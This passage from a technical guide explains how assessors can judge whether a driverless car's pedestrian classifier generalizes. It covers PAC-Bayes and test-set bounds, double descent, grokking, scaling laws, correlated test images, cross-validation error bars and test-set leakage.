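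Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, found that networks trained on structured data can be compressed further than researchers had realized. They obtained tighter bounds than earlier work and argued that compression alone explains much of how networks generalize. *Position* (2025), an audit of generalization measures, disputes this. It argues that the bounds are tight partly because they start from a large training error in the compressed network, whereas the original network often has almost none. It also objects that the complexity term stays nearly flat as the training set grows, although a good explanation should reflect how extra data change the difficulty of the problem. The dispute is mostly about explanation, so an assessor can still use a valid bound that is tight for an uninteresting reason, provided it covers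 the network in the car.

*Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) points out that conventional PAC-Bayes bounds do not certify the single network that training produces. Bounds had succeeded in image classification only with fairly small networks and large training sets. The paper proposes merging existing networks. If developers merge ten networks trained on other data and fit only ten 32-bit mixing weights, the description needs 320 bits. With 10,000 images, the simple formula then limits the gap to 0.11, however large the ten networks are.

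Other recent papers try to bound the error of a trained network without modifying it. Than and Phan (2025) offer such bounds in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, and *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) derives bounds from the quality of a network's internal representations. However, any bound below 100% counts as non-vacuous, which is a low standard. A bound of 40% on a hard task might advance the theory, but it wouldn't help decide whether a classifier misses 0.5% of pedestrians or 5%.

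### Measures without guarantees, and the appeal to simplicity

Even if a bound is far too large, developers could use the complexity measure behind it to choose between networks, provided that the measure reliably ranks them by their generalization gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 small image classifiers. They varied settings such as the step size and the number of layers, and checked whether each measure rose and fell with the gap. Some measures of flatness, meaning how far the weights can move before the training error rises, did well. Several measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some tended to be lower for networks with larger gaps.

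These results were averages over many settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that a real explanation should work in every setting, and looked at the worst cases. None of the measures it tested was reliable across all settings. Zhang and colleagues had already found a counterexample when they fitted two linear models to MNIST, one on raw pixels and one on preprocessed images. The second had larger weights, with a norm of 390 against 220, but half the test error. An assessor should therefore not accept small weights or a flat minimum as evidence that a particular network will generalize. Even a measure that ranked networks perfectly would not give the size of their error.

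Many researchers believe that networks generalize because training tends to find simple solutions. They want to explain why networks can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, sometimes better as they grow larger (double descent). *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) shows why this is hard to explain with classical bounds. Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier would get 2% of images wrong. A network that fits its training labels perfectly will then have an error rate on new images at least two points above its training error, however many images the developers collect.

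Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem supports the appeal to simplicity. The classical theorems connect generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of models, meaning how few labellings the class can fit. The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the individual network that training selects. That simplicity depends on the code used to describe the network, since a code that gives one network a short description gives another a long one. Counting parameters is not a reliable measure of simplicity either, because the class of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has only one parameter, $\alpha$, but infinite VC dimension.

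PAC-Bayes compression bounds look like an exception because they apply to individual networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the code chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the task and does not follow from the theorem. Once a developer has found such a network, the guarantee holds without any further assumption about simplicity. But describing a network as simple, or its outputs as smooth, does not give an assessor any limit on the error.

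### Generalization bounds in aviation guidance

Aviation has come closer than the car industry to asking for such limits. In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft, published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. Its main example was a network that finds the runway in camera images to help an aircraft land. The report discussed generalization bounds from learning theory as a possible source of assurance. In concept papers on machine learning, first issued in 2021 and extended in 2024, EASA then asked applicants to quantify how well their models generalize. This guidance for early applicants is not binding.

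It is sensible to ask for a bound, because the applicant must then state a number and the assumptions behind it. However, a bound calculated from the training data would rarely be low enough. For the invented classifier it would be 17, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even Dziugaite and Roy's bounds of 16% to 22%, for the much easier task of sorting digits into two classes, would not support a claim that a network finds the runway 99% of the time.

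### The same calculation with fresh images

Test images that played no part in training or tuning remove the term that made the bound so large. The developers fixed the network before anyone used these images, so there is one candidate to consider instead of $2^{800{,}000{,}000}$, and $k$ is zero. For 10,000 i.i.d. images and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.012$$

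The invented classifier made errors on 0.5% of its test images, so its true error would be at most 1.7%. A sharper version of the inequality, which Dziugaite and Roy also use, takes the low error count into account and lowers the bound to about 0.7%. Neither bound depends on the number of weights. To get the same margin of 1.2 percentage points from a million training images, the developers would need a network they could describe in about 430 bits, enough for 13 weights.

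One practical advantage of bounds from training data is that they leave every labelled image available for training. This could matter in medicine, where a hospital may have only a few hundred scans of a rare disease. But a company that records video on every drive can easily set aside 10,000 images for testing, and a bound calculated from those is far more informative.

Both calculations assume that the images are independent and come from the same source as the images the network will classify in use. Hartmann and Richter (2023), in *Transgressing the boundaries*, stress that the expected error describes performance only if the distribution of the data stays the same after training. The images in the invented test set are already not independent, because many come from the same drive, so the data do not justify the limit of 1.7%.

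## Judging whether a network is overfitted or undertrained

Developers usually judge a network from its learning curves, and seldom calculate a generalization bound. The curves plot the network's loss on the training set and on the tuning set after each epoch, which is one pass through all the training images. If both losses are still falling, the network is undertrained. If the training loss keeps falling while the tuning loss rises, the network is overfitting, and the developers stop training and go back to the weights that gave the lowest tuning loss. This method, called early stopping, needs a tuning set because choosing the stopping point on test images would make the test error look lower than it is.

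Developers compare network sizes in much the same way, by training a small, a medium and a large version and keeping the one with the lowest tuning loss.

### The U-shaped curve

Both habits come from classical statistics, in which the error on new data first falls and then rises as a model becomes more flexible. Suppose an engineer measures a car's braking distance at ten speeds, with some error each time, and fits a curve. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a straight line is too rigid and a parabola fits well. A polynomial with ten coefficients passes through all ten points exactly, so it also fits the measurement errors and can swing wildly between the points. Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias, the error from a model being too rigid, and variance, the error from a model being too sensitive to the particular sample. Longer training works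 like extra flexibility because it gives the weights more time to fit the peculiarities of individual images.

The U-shaped curve remains a good guide for networks that are too small to fit all their training labels. *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that fitting them all takes about one weight per training image, multiplied by the number of classes if there are more than two. For ImageNet that would be about a billion weights, more than many ImageNet networks had. This estimate seems too high, since Zhang and colleagues trained a network with roughly 25 million weights that fitted nearly all the true ImageNet labels.

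For the invented pedestrian classifier, with two classes and a million training images, the rule gives a million weights. The classifier has 25 million, so it can probably fit every training label, and its developers cannot assume that a larger version would do worse.

### When the loss rises and the error falls

The result of early stopping also depends on which quantity the developers watch. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) notes that practitioners often see small gains in accuracy after the tuning loss has stopped falling. This can happen because the loss on an image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers.

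Suppose that after ten epochs a network mislabels 2% of the tuning images. It gives the correct class a score of 0.30 on those images and 0.95 on the rest, so the average loss is

$$0.98 \times 0.051 + 0.02 \times 1.20 \approx 0.074$$

After thirty epochs it mislabels only 1%, but gives the correct class a score of 0.0001 on those images and 0.99 on the rest:

$$0.99 \times 0.010 + 0.01 \times 9.2 \approx 0.102$$

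The error has halved, although the loss has risen by more than a third. Developers who stop training at the lowest loss keep the network with twice as many wrong labels, while those who stop at the lowest error keep an overconfident network, which matters if the planner uses its scores.

### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues also tested what happens when a model grows past the point where it can fit every label. They used 10,000 MNIST digits and a simple model that computes random features of each image and trains only the weights on those features. The test error followed the U-shaped curve at first, then peaked when there were as many features as images. At that peak, the model was no better than guessing. With more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U, a pattern they named double descent. A network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, behaved similarly.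 It should need about 40,000 weights, or some 50 hidden units, to fit every label.

The braking example suggests a cause. Only one polynomial with ten coefficients passes through ten given points, even if it swings wildly between them. With a thousand coefficients, many polynomials do, and a fitting method biased toward small coefficients can find a smooth one. Belkin and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias in neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in a linear model too, so it is not peculiar to deep learning. The paper adds that PAC-Bayes bounds can track the second descent, in which larger models fit about equally well but can be more compressible.

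In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the pattern in more realistic image classifiers. They trained versions of ResNet18, a widely used design, at many widths for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, after replacing 15% of the training labels with wrong ones. As the width increased, the test error fell, rose and fell again.

The same pattern appeared as training went on. With 20% wrong labels, a large ResNet's test error fell, rose around the point where the network could fit nearly all its training labels, and then fell again. In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the final test error was below the first minimum, so a developer who stopped training when the error first rose would have kept a worse network. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit their training labels, did better with early stopping.

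More data can even make performance worse, as on a translation task where some networks did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. Fitting more examples takes a larger network, so the extra data moved the peak in test error towards the size of these networks. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. They expect odd behaviour when this number is close to the size of the training set.

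Double descent is probably a minor risk for a pedestrian classifier. Without the wrong labels, the ResNets' error on CIFAR-10 only levelled off, though it did peak on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Early stopping usually removed the effect, and Nakkiran and colleagues report only one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, add that the effect generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers, a newer type of image network. They attribute this to regularization, which most developers use anyway.

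But labels for real driving data also contain mistakes, and an assessor cannot tell from one network size where the peak lies. If a classifier only just fits its training labels, the developers should also train a clearly smaller and a clearly larger version.

### Grokking

In a few experiments, tuning accuracy stayed near chance long after the network had learned its training set, then rose to almost 100%. Power and colleagues discovered this with a small transformer of about 400,000 weights, which they trained on half of the 9,312 entries in a table of division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps around at 97 as a clock does at 12). The network got nearly all of these entries right within 1,000 training steps, but it barely generalized until about 100,000 steps and needed nearly a million to get the other half right. Tuning loss rose between roughly 100 and 100,000 steps, so any ordinary stopping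 rule would have ended training before the network generalized.

This delayed generalization is called grokking. It was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. On another task, removing one percentage point of the training data increased the time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, the training and tuning curves stayed closer together.

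Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the effect on images, but only by cutting MNIST from 60,000 training images to 1,000 and enlarging the initial weights. They explain the delay by the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit the training images in many ways, most of which generalize badly. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, gradually brings the network down to a size at which it generalizes. The time this takes is about

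$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

where $w_0$ is the initial size of the weights, $w_c$ the size at which the network generalizes and $\gamma$ the strength of the weight decay. Weight decay a tenth as strong makes the wait ten times as long. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that such delays occur in ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. They also showed that developers can lengthen or remove the delay through the training settings.

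Jeffares and van der Schaar report that attempts to observe ordinary grokking in realistic settings have failed so far. An assessor therefore has no reason to demand a thousand times more training for a classifier trained on a million images with standard settings.

A more plausible concern is that the network may still be changing slowly while its curve is flat. *Grokking Explained* (2025) produced delayed generalization in synthetic data by including only a few examples of some subcategories. If the same happens with photographs, a network might learn to recognize people on crutches well after its average error has levelled off. Jeffares and van der Schaar also cite studies in which performance on data from other sources, or on images altered to mislead the network, kept improving after results on the ordinary tuning data had stopped improving. Developers cannot identify the cause from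 the curve alone, because similar curves can arise for different reasons (*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, 2026).

### Predicting the benefit of more data

Learning curves describe runs that developers have already made. Scaling laws let them estimate what a larger run would achieve, and they are the best partial theory available for this. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, use the form

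$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the amount of training data. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal model would have. The other two terms are the loss added by the network's limited size and by limited training data. Experimenters find $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by fitting the formula to many runs. Nobody can yet calculate them for a new task, and Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among their field's open problems.

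Error rates often follow a similar curve. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian classifier train the same network on 62,500, 250,000 and 1,000,000 images and find tuning errors of 1.7%, 0.9% and 0.5%. The first fourfold increase in data removed 0.8 points and the second removed 0.4, so the next should remove 0.2 and leave an error of 0.3%. The curve through the three points is

$$\text{error} = 0.1\% + 0.4\% \times \sqrt{\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{D}}$$

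On this forecast the error would never drop below 0.1%, however many images of the same kind the developers collected.

A small change in one measured error can change the forecast a lot. The middle run's 0.9% error is 90 wrong labels out of 10,000 tuning images. If it had made 85 mistakes instead, the same calculation would predict an error of 0.36% for four million images and a floor of about 0.25%. The developers need more than three runs, and they should fit the curve to the smaller runs and check whether it predicts the error of the largest.

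### How language models came to be undertrained

A scaling law can fit well and still lead to bad decisions. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to language models and concluded that developers with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. Other laboratories broadly followed this advice, and most large models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

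Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the compute. They tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher used the same compute budget, but it has 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and beat Gopher by more than seven points, showing that the larger models of the time had been undertrained.

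According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan's team had treated the loss partway through a long run as the result of a shorter one. Developers usually reduce the step size towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss, so the partway figure was too high. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces much of the discrepancy to Kaplan's team working with small models and leaving out the embedding weights, which turn tokens into numbers. Whichever explanation matters more, the pedestrian classifier's developers should train a separate network to completion for each point on their data curve rather than read the points off a single run.

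"Undertrained" has a narrower meaning in this debate than elsewhere. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest training loss for a fixed amount of training compute, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only in that sense. Developers often train a small model far past the ratio because a small model takes less compute to run. A car's computer also has limited capacity, so a small classifier trained for a long time may be the better choice even if training it is not the most efficient use of compute.

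### Scaling laws for driving

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, a driverless taxi company, tested whether driving models follow such laws. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Their models take in five seconds of traffic and predict the movements of eight road users, which can include the car itself, over the next 11 seconds. The loss fell as a power law in training compute. The best model size grew with compute to the power of 0.63, so with ten times the compute, the best model was about 4.3 times as large. For the same compute, the best language model would be about 50 times as large as the best driving model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need relatively more data to learn the less common kinds of driving.

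Waymo also ran the models in a simulator, where the car's own actions change what happens next. A model can predict recorded traffic well and still drive badly, and earlier studies had found that prediction scores and driving scores did not match. In Waymo's study, simulated driving improved as the loss fell. This is encouraging for planning, but the models received the positions and speeds of road users as input, so the study provides no scaling law for the network that has to find those road users in a camera image.

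A scaling law for perception would not predict particular failures either. In the forecast above, the developers expect 30 errors instead of 50 on 10,000 images, but they don't know which 20 will disappear. All 20 might be mailboxes mistaken for people, while the network still misses the same pedestrians. If one image in 10,000 shows a wheelchair user and the network always mislabels it, this raises the average error by only 0.01 percentage points. A variation of five errors between runs would hide that increase.

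### Diagnosing a network from its weights

An assessor may receive a network without its training data or learning curves. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks without access to training or testing data*, proposed judging such networks from their weights alone. For each layer they take the matrix of weights $W$, with $n$ rows, and calculate the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W/n$. These measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. In a layer with random weights the eigenvalues lie in a limited band. Training usually produces some that are much larger, and their density often falls roughly as a power law:

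$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

This exponent $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the scaling law. Half as many eigenvalues lie above 20 as above 10 if it is 2, and one thirty-second as many if it is 6. Under the method's rule of thumb, layers with an exponent between 2 and 6 count as well trained, those above 6 as undertrained and those below 2 as possibly overfitted.

Martin, Peng and Mahoney applied this to hundreds of published networks for images and language. Among networks of the same design, measures based on the exponent matched the ranking by reported accuracy well. They also separated well-trained from poorly trained networks better than the size of the weights did. For instance, the exponents were generally higher in the first GPT language model than in GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on more and better data. The method was empirical at first, but in 2025 Martin and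 Hinrichs published SETOL, a theory that uses statistical physics to explain why an exponent of 2 should be ideal. They tested its assumptions in detail on a small three-layer network and compared its predictions with large published models.

There are few independent tests. Meng and Yao (2023) trained many networks and found that large eigenvalues were more likely to appear when the classification task was hard, for example because the data were noisy. The exponent therefore depends on the task as well as on the quality of training. Meng and Yao still used the eigenvalues to decide when to stop training, with little loss of accuracy. Martin and Mahoney themselves found that, in networks from a public contest, the exponent worked well among networks with the same number of layers but could fail when they pooled networks of different depths.

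An exponent of 8 in one layer of the pedestrian classifier would be a reason to ask the developers how they trained it. Because the exponents are calculated without any images, a value of 3 in every layer would not be evidence that the classifier recognizes pedestrians at night. Two companies could install the same network on different cameras and have very different error rates, though the exponents would be identical.

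### Evidence to request from the developers

The most useful evidence takes developers little extra work, because they produce much of it anyway. An assessor can ask for the complete training and tuning loss curves, the error rates, and at least one run that continues well beyond the chosen stopping point. These would show whether the curves rise or fall a second time, and whether the loss rises while the error falls.

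The developers should also repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and the order of the images. If five runs give tuning errors between 0.4% and 0.7%, a difference of 0.1 percentage points between two network sizes may be due to the seeds rather than the sizes. Runs with almost equal tuning errors can differ widely under stress tests, so the assessor needs to know which run produced the network in the car and how the developers chose it.

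Developers should plot error against the amount of training data separately for each important condition. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of night images in the tuning set. If it mislabels only 0.1% of the night images it trained on, it has overfitted to a small number of night drives, and training on more night drives should help. If it mislabels 9% of the night images it trained on, it may be undertrained on night images, or the images may be too dark to classify. To find out which, developers can ask people to label the same images without seeing the existing labels. If these people can't find the pedestrians either, the car needs a better camera or another sensor.

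## Measuring the error with a test set or cross-validation

Once the developers have settled on a network, they can count its errors on images that played no part in training or tuning. If these images are independent and come from the same source as those the network will classify in use, the count follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. An assessor can then calculate an exact limit on the true error, which is tighter than the limit given by Hoeffding's inequality.

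### The exact limit for 50 errors

The 95% upper limit is the error rate $p$ at which a result as good as the one observed would have a probability of only 5%. For 50 errors in 10,000 images, it is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{50} \binom{10{,}000}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{10{,}000-i} = 0.05$$

which is about 0.63%. A common shortcut, adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured rate, gives 0.62%. The shortcut breaks down when errors are very rare. For a test without any errors it gives a limit of zero, as if the network were perfect.

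The exact calculation becomes simple in that case. A network with error rate $p$ labels $n$ independent images correctly with probability $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 0.05 gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

So 10,000 images without an error support a claim that the error rate is below 0.03%, and a claim that it is below one in a million requires three million. If the network makes one error, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. The developers have to fix the number of images in advance, because the limit no longer has 95% confidence if they keep adding images until the result is good enough.

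### Images from the same drive

The limit of 0.63% treats the test images as 10,000 separate pieces of evidence. In fact they come from 100 drives, and images from one drive share the camera, most of the weather and often the same pedestrians. Survey statisticians have this problem when they interview several members of each household. They divide the sample size $n$ by a number called the design effect:

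$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of images per drive and $\rho$ is the correlation between the network's errors on two images from the same drive. A correlation of 0.5 means that if the network misclassifies one image, it also misclassifies about half the others from that drive. With 100 images per drive, the design effect is 50.5, and the 10,000 images provide about as much information as 198 independent ones. An error rate of 0.5% is about one error in 198, for which the exact upper limit is about 2.4%.

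An assessor can estimate the correlation by counting the errors in each drive. The same 50 errors could give very different limits:

| Where the 50 errors occurred | Correlation | Effective number of images | Upper limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error in each of 50 drives | about 0 | 10,000 | 0.63% |
| Five errors in each of 10 drives | 0.04 | 2,200 | 0.83% |
| All 50 errors in one drive | 0.5 | 200 | 2.4% |

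A single bad drive, perhaps one into a low sun, gives only a rough estimate of the correlation. As a check, the assessor can count drives instead of images. One bad drive in 100 is compatible with up to 4.7% of all drives being bad. If 4.7% are bad and the network mislabels half the images on each, its error is about 2.3%, close to the figure in the table. But the network could do worse on other bad drives.

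Labelling more images from the same drives hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 images from each of the 100 drives would still be worth only 200 independent images. Ten images from each of 1,000 drives would be worth about 1,800, with no more labelling than in the original test. The drives may also resemble each other, for instance if the same two cars recorded all of them in one city in July. In that case, even the number of drives overstates the evidence.

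### Splitting by drive, place and date

Correlation between test images and training images does more harm. Suppose the developers pool all their images and put a random 80% into the training set. For 96% of the remaining images, at least one of the images taken a tenth of a second before and after is in the training set. A network that has memorized this neighbouring image can label the test image correctly without learning anything that helps it recognize a new pedestrian. Developers should therefore assign whole drives to one set or the other.

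Separate drives can still pass the same places. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2024) examines nuScenes and another driving dataset used to test networks that map the road from sensor data. In nuScenes, more than 80% of the tuning and test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. Splitting the data by location instead lowered the scores of some methods by more than 45 points out of 100. A pedestrian classifier depends less on location than a mapping network does, but it can still learn that a particular dark shape beside a particular bus stop is a bin.

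Splitting by date tests whether a network trained on last year's data can handle this year's clothes, scooters and roadworks. The right split depends on what the company wants to claim. If it wants to launch in cities where it has not yet driven, it should keep entire cities out of training. The assessor should treat the number of test cities as the sample size, because good results in three cities are weak evidence about a fourth.

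### Whether the test images are a random sample

Even when test images are independent, a binomial limit on the error applies only to the population from which they were randomly drawn. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that image datasets hardly ever meet this condition. Dataset creators usually choose the classes, decide how many images each should have, and fill them with whatever they can photograph or find online. Survey researchers call this quota sampling. It gives reliable estimates only under strong assumptions, such as that selection within each group is close to random and that each group's true size is known from another source. For example, if 5% of the test images show night scenes but the cars will do 20% of their driving at night, developers will underestimate the overall error of a network that performs worse in the dark.

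Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that testing on withheld images has little statistical foundation and that larger datasets will not help. They recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead. They argue partly that any dataset is a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images. That would not matter if the dataset were a random sample, because a random sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on the population's. A random poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a country as for a city.

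Their objection to quota samples is stronger, but it applies less to a company with its own cars. In their example, a hospital collects every X-ray it takes in a year, and these can serve as a random sample of its X-rays if little changes from year to year. A company can similarly record all its drives and pick some at random. The limit then holds for those cars on those routes. It does not hold if engineers keep only the recordings that looked interesting, as they often do to save storage. Studying the network's decisions may expose a reliance on orange shirts, but it does not produce an error rate, so an assessor who needs one still has to sample.

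Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, estimate the error of a network that detects obstacles in front of freight trains. They analyse the network mathematically to divide the possible images into classes, then use these classes in a statistical test that gives an upper confidence limit on the remaining error. They argue that testers have to take the network's internal structure into account to show that they have tested it thoroughly. An assessor would still need to know how often each class of image occurs in operation.

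### What cross-validation estimates

Developers with little data may prefer cross-validation to setting aside a test set. They split the images into parts, called folds, and for each fold they train a network on the other folds and test it on that one. Each image is tested once, so the measured error covers the whole dataset, but it combines results from several networks.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model fitted to the data at hand from the average error of models fitted to other samples of the same size. They proved that, for least-squares linear regression with normally distributed noise of constant variance, cross-validation estimates the average error better than it estimates the fitted model's error. The fitted model's true error depends on its coefficients, but the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals (the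 differences between the data and the fitted curve), which are statistically independent of the coefficients for given inputs. The estimate therefore gives no information about whether this particular fit is better or worse than usual.

Suppose two engineers each measure a car's braking distance at the same ten speeds and fit a parabola. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the first engineer's cross-validation result is exactly as informative about the error of the second engineer's parabola as the second engineer's own result is.

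Nobody has proved this for neural networks. In simulations of logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the estimate and the true error of the fitted model, and they found a weak one in regularized regression. The distinction matters little when a model has few coefficients and plenty of data, because all the fits are then nearly the same. It could matter for a network whose weights depend heavily on the random seed.

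### Error bars on cross-validation

The usual confidence interval for cross-validation treats the errors on all $n$ images as independent. But each image helps to train the networks that are tested on the other folds, so the errors are correlated. With $K$ folds of $s = n/K$ images each, the average error has the variance

$$\frac{v + (s-1)\,c_{\text{same}} + (n-s)\,c_{\text{other}}}{n}$$

Here $v$ is the variance of a single error, $c_{\text{same}}$ the covariance of two errors in one fold and $c_{\text{other}}$ that of two errors in different folds. The usual interval includes only $v$. For 10,000 images and five folds, $c_{\text{other}}$ has 8,000 times the weight of $v$. A correlation of 0.0001 between errors in different folds would therefore raise the variance by 80%.

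Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of the variance of a cross-validation error estimate from a single run for every kind of data. The errors in a run are correlated, and we can't tell from one run how they would vary together on new data. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 observations and 1,000 features, 90% confidence intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%. They would have had to be 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10% rate.

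Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation as a repair. Developers set one fold aside, run cross-validation on the rest, and compare the resulting estimate with the error on the fold they set aside. They repeat this for many random splits and subtract the noise that comes from the small size of each fold, which shows how far off cross-validation typically is. In a very similar simulation, the new intervals missed the true error 13% of the time. The disadvantage is that, with ten folds and the 200 random splits used in the simulations, developers would have to train at least 11,000 models.

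Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, avoid the extra training by estimating a different quantity, the average error of the $K$ models that cross-validation trained. They proved that simple intervals for this average become accurate in large samples if the data are i.i.d. and the learning method is stable, which roughly means that replacing one training example hardly affects the losses on new data. Older intervals with finite-sample guarantees were far too wide to be useful. In one regression experiment, the narrowest was 91 times as wide as the widest interval from the new method. But images from the same drive are not i.i.d., and with $K = 5$ the new interval covers the average error of the five networks, not the error of a sixth that the developers train on all the data and install.

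Deep-learning teams seldom use cross-validation for their final figures, mainly because they would need to train five or ten networks, and one large network can take days or weeks. They also tend to have enough images for a separate test set, which measures the installed network's error directly. Cross-validation is more useful for comparing training methods or finding out how much the error varies between places. Developers with data from eight cities could train eight networks, each on seven of the cities, and test each one on the city left out. If the errors ranged from 0.3% to 4%, the assessor would know not to rely on an average of 0.9%.

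In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) tested ordinary intervals on 2,047 tabular datasets, typically with about 1,900 rows each. Roth set aside half the rows of each dataset, ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest, and checked whether a nominal 95% interval contained the score on the half set aside. It did in only 55% of cases. A standard correction for the small number of folds raised this to 70%, and the widest interval Roth tried reached 87%.

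These percentages probably make the intervals look worse than they are, because the score from the half kept aside is noisy too. By a rough calculation, even a perfect 95% interval would contain that score only about 83% of the time, though 55% is still far lower. The work is a single-author preprint, written and analysed with a language model as a principal tool. It contains no image data, so it is a warning about the method and not an estimate for pedestrian classifiers.

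### Leakage

Leakage means that information from the test data reaches the network or the people choosing it. It is common even in published science. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 294 papers from 17 fields that leakage had affected.

Roth also compared kinds of leakage by running each analysis once correctly and once with a deliberate mistake, then measuring the change in AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Preprocessing leakage, which textbooks often warn about, inflated AUC by less than 0.005 in Roth's tables. An example is using the test images to calculate the average brightness that the program subtracts from every image. Selection leakage had a larger effect. Picking the best of ten configurations by their test results raised AUC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds raised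 it by 0.045.

Part of the 0.040 gain is real, because Roth compared the best of ten configurations with one chosen at random, and some configurations are better than others. In datasets with 100,000 rows, a gain of 0.035 remained, which Roth attributes mostly to real differences between methods. The gain from choosing seeds shrank to 0.005 at 10,000 rows, as expected if it was mostly luck.

Copying test rows into the training data inflated the results more for flexible models than for simple ones. Roth tested no neural networks in these experiments, but they can also memorize, so near-identical images in the training and test sets are a concern. In a small group of 14 datasets with real dates, scores were 0.023 lower on average when testing on later data than on randomly chosen data, although the difference varied widely.

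The invented classifier's error count could be misleadingly low if developers had picked it from many networks for its test result. If they trained 100 networks, each with a true error rate of exactly 0.5%, and tested each on its own 10,000 independent images, the expected count would be 50 errors per network, but the best result would be only about 34. With one shared test set the gap would be smaller, because similar networks tend to fail on the same images.

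### Using the same test set again

Most teams test more than once, changing the network in response to each result. The description-length bound covers this case too. Suppose the developers learn nothing about the test set except the answers to $q$ yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the new version better than the old one?" They could then end up with at most $2^q$ different networks, so $q$ replaces the number of bits $k$ in the formula. For 10,000 independent images, the margin above the test error grows from 1.2 percentage points with no questions to 6 points after 100.

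Developers can make a test score misleading by reusing the same test images many times, at least if they try. For example, they could start with 500 programs that guess "pedestrian" or "not pedestrian" at random. They test each program on the same 10,000 images, reverse the answers of any that scored below 50%, and let all 500 vote. The vote will be right about 57% of the time on those images, but 50% of the time on new ones.

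*The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a way to reuse a test set safely many more times. Developers see test results only through a program. If a network's test score is close to its training score, the program reports only the training score. Otherwise it reports the test score with random noise added. The developers learn little about individual test images, so the scores stay valid for longer.

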